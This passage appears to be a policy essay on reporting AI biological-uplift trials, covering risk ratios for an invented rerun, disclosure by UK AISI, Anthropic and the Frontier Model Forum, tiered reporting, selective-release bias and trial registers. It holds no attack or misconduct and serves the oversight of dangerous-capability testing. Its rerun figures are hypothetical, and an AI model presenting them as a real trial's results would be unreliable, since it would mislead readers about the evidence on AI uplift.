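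> In a randomized trial of 120 novices, 8 of the 60 with the model and 5 of the 60 with the internet alone completed a sequence of laboratory tasks (risk ratio 1.6, 95% interval 0.56 to 4.6). The result is inconclusive because it is compatible with both no uplift and a doubling of the success rate. Before the trial, an outside panel had chosen a doubling as the smallest effect that would matter, but a trial of this size had only a 24% chance of detecting one. Combined with the 2025 Active Site trial, the risk ratio is 1.2 (0.5 to 2.7), which is also inconclusive. An independent reviewer has checked these figures against the original plan and the full data.

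The combined estimate comes from the Mantel–Haenszel method. The Active Site trial had 4 of 77 successes against 5 of 76, so the pooled ratio is

(4 × 76 / 153 + 8 × 60 / 120) / (5 × 77 / 153 + 5 × 60 / 120) = 5.99 / 5.02 = 1.19.

On a logarithmic scale, the pooled interval is about a third narrower than the Active Site trial's. The pooled one-sided upper bound is about 2.3, slightly above the Active Site trial's 2.2, because the rerun raised the estimate as well as making it more precise. The two trials' results are consistent, since a gap this large between them would arise by chance about 40% of the time. The Bayes factor for no effect over a doubling is only 1.8 for the two trials together, compared with 2.4 for the Active Site trial alone. The rerun therefore slightly weakens the case against a doubling, so the press office is wrong to present it as confirmation.

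If the rerun used a newer model, the public summary should say so next to the combined estimate, because that estimate would then be an average across two models rather than a measure of either one.

### How institutes and companies report now

UK AISI reports an odds ratio of 4.7 in its written-task study, with an interval of 2.8 to 7.9. A reader can use the interval to estimate the size of the study. If it is an ordinary 95% interval, the standard error of the log odds ratio is about 0.26, which requires at least 130 protocols from each group.

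Readers can't make such a calculation from the institute's two sentences on its wet-lab studies. UK AISI says it withholds details of high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, which is a good reason not to describe the tasks but doesn't explain why the number of participants should be secret. The institute has been more open about cyberattacks, which are also a sensitive subject. It commissioned a randomized trial of whether AI helps less-skilled people carry them out, and RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* states that 157 people took part. UK AISI also says it hopes to release more of its wet-lab results.

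When a report is short, journalists are left to supply what it omits. The news site Transformer covered the institute's findings under the headline *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The article reported 4.7 times the odds as "almost five times more likely". If a third of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the same odds ratio would mean that about 70% of the other group had, which is roughly twice the proportion. The article also says that the institute tested this ability in a real wet lab, but the institute says it checked selected protocols there to validate its scoring. The headline depends partly on the two wet-lab sentences, and readers can't tell whether it is justified because UK AISI hasn't said how novices without a model performed.

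Anthropic publishes more than most companies about its written uplift trials. The Future of Life Institute's summary of the Claude Opus 4 trial gives the group sizes and names the two firms that supplied participants and the outside grader, the accounting firm Deloitte. The trial used a version of the model with its safeguards removed. Readers still have to guess what the "±" after each score means.

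Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 already uses the word "inconclusive" for a test of whether the model can run an online influence campaign. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its risk thresholds, but the company declined to draw a conclusion because the test seemed too easy and used simulated people as targets. Those flaws concern what the test measures, whereas an underpowered trial has too little data. Still, the example shows that a company can publish an awkward result, say that it doesn't settle the matter, and explain why.

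### A full report and a public summary

The most detailed proposal for dividing public from restricted information comes from the industry itself. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts information into three tiers:

| Tier | Readers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, type of participants, models tested, main findings, limitations |
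| 2 | Governments, other developers and trusted researchers | Detailed threat models, in-depth methods, full interpretation of results |
| 3 | The developer and those directly responsible for safeguards | Specific vulnerabilities, private datasets |

The Forum wants the in-depth methods of uplift studies to stay in the second tier or remain private, but it lists statistical power among the limitations that companies should disclose publicly. It also wants the public to know how participants performed. It doesn't explicitly ask for the number of participants and successes in each arm, but readers need these numbers to check a claim about power. Publishing them would fit the Forum's approach because they reveal nothing about methods.

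For the invented rerun, the public summary would contain the eight items in the table above. The full report for vetted readers would add the tasks, the results for each, the complete plan with every amendment, the analysis code, and transcripts with names removed. Some channels for this already exist. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several AI developers share many details of their tests with outside organisations such as national AI institutes.

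The public then depends on the vetted readers, so one of them should sign a short statement. The reviewer should confirm that the margin and endpoint in the summary match those in a dated plan, that the counts match the data, and that the summary omits no planned outcome that would change the verdict. "We have reviewed the study" is too vague to be useful. The reviewer should also disclose any ties to the sponsor. In the Active Site trial, two of the ten members of the advisory board that authorised publication represented funders. The paper discloses this, so readers can take it into account.

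Small numbers can identify people even without names. A result such as "five of 60" is harmless if the company recruited from the public and keeps the list of participants secret. It is riskier in a study like the Los Alamos pilot, where ten colleagues took part and others in the building may know who they were. Breakdowns are riskier than totals because, if only one person over 50 used the model, a table of results by age shows how that person did. The sponsor should publish the totals for each arm and share breakdowns by age, education or test score only with vetted readers.

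Statistical offices often suppress counts below about five. In a wet-lab trial, this rule would remove the most important number, since the Active Site trial had four successes in its LLM arm. Publishing the interval without the counts doesn't protect anyone, because readers can work out the counts. With 60 people in each arm, only eight and five successes give a ratio of 1.6 and an interval from 0.56 to 4.6. Readers could also work out the rerun's results from a pooled estimate, because the Active Site counts are public. If the totals would identify someone, the sponsor can publish the number of participants, the margin and the verdict, and ask the outside reviewer to confirm the rest.

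Counts can also reveal a dangerous capability. If nobody in the internet arm passes a particular task and eight people in the LLM arm do, an attacker can learn which obstacle the model removes. This is a strong reason to restrict results for separate tasks, and perhaps to delay naming the model. The reason is much weaker for an inconclusive result on a sequence of tasks reported under a general name, because an attacker learns very little from a trial that doesn't show whether the model helps. A sponsor therefore has less reason to hide the counts for an inconclusive verdict than for "uplift shown".

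### What selective release does to the record

Honest reports of single trials can still mislead as a group if sponsors choose which ones to release. Suppose companies conduct ten reruns, each the size of the Active Site trial, and every model tested truly doubles the success rate from 6.6%. The standard error of each log risk ratio is about 0.52. By chance, the estimated risk ratio will be below 2 in about five of the trials and above 2 in the other five.

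Estimates that follow a bell curve lie on average 0.80 standard errors from the centre, which here is 0.42. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the five lower estimates average 0.69 − 0.42 = 0.27, a ratio of about 1.3. The five higher ones average 0.69 + 0.42 = 1.11, a ratio of about 3.0. Anyone who pools only the released trials gets these results:

| Trials released | Pooled risk ratio (90% interval) | Apparent verdict with a margin of 2 |
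|---|---|---|
| All ten | 2.0 (1.5 to 2.6) | Uplift shown |
| Only the five reassuring ones | 1.3 (0.9 to 1.9) | Uplift above the margin ruled out |
| Only the five alarming ones | 3.0 (2.1 to 4.4) | Uplift shown, and more than a doubling |

If companies release only the reassuring trials, the public record seems to rule out an effect that every model has, even if the companies report every number and verdict from those trials accurately. Further trials make this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong value.

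Releasing only alarming results is as misleading as releasing only reassuring ones. If the models have no effect, about one trial in eight will still produce an estimate of a doubling or more. If only those trials were made public, the average published ratio would be about 2.7. Companies have more reason to release reassuring results, but a leaker, a campaign group or an agency seeking a bigger budget might prefer to release alarming ones.

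A register of every trial that starts would expose both problems. If it listed ten trials and results were available for only five, readers could calculate what the other five would have to show to change the conclusion. A register of completed trials would be less useful, because a sponsor could abandon a trial that was going badly and never list it.

Medicine and economics already have such registers, and McCaslin and colleagues point to several as models for uplift trials. A register for confidential trials needs only a few additions. The public entry could give the sponsor, the start date, the planned number of participants and the date by which a summary is due. The sponsor would deposit the full plan with a government institute or publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the document. When the results appear, a reviewer can check that the plan matches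 the code. If even the sponsor's name is too sensitive, the institute could publish only totals, such as "twelve trials started, seven reported, two overdue".

A public announcement can disclose a trial before its results are released. Before the Active Site results came out, the Frontier Model Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* described the trial, its two arms and its funders. It also said that an advisory board would review the results and decide whether and when to release them. If the board had withheld the results, the public would still have known that the trial had taken place.

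### Whether to publish null and positive results

There are good arguments for being more open about reassuring results than alarming ones. A null result is of little use to an attacker, and a company that uses one to justify weaker safeguards should let others check it. The Forum reports that some experts want more transparency whenever a company claims that a model lacks a capability. But if a model has crossed a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only an overall level of risk. Publishing more might draw attention to an unfixed weakness or tell attackers which model to use.

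People may misread a null result as proof of safety, which is a reason to publish the interval and the three-way verdict with it. This risk is also the main argument against publishing null results, but secrecy doesn't remove it, because the company's own executives will still see the result and may misread it too, with fewer critics to correct them.

Positive results have public value too. Other developers may have models with the same ability, and governments may need to tighten controls on materials or prepare their health services. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients kept taking it. The case shows what can happen when a company alone decides which safety results the public sees, though the comparison is imperfect because publishing a painkiller's risks doesn't help anyone cause harm with it.

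A policy that depends on the result also reveals it. If companies always publish null results and stay silent about positive ones, anyone who sees an overdue entry in the register can guess what the trial found. Without a register, the result is harder to guess, but the bias in the table above goes unnoticed. A sponsor can avoid both problems by fixing the format and date of the summary before it knows the result, for instance six months after the last session whatever the trial finds. The delay then gives the company time to repair its safeguards without revealing the result.

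The fixed summary should always contain the counts, the interval and the verdict, with results for separate tasks reserved for vetted readers. A delay may be justified if a trial shows that a model anyone can download gives novices a dangerous new ability, and nobody can then repair its safeguards. A government body, not the sponsor, should decide how long to delay the summary, and the register should record the decision. An inconclusive result like eight against five does not justify a delay.
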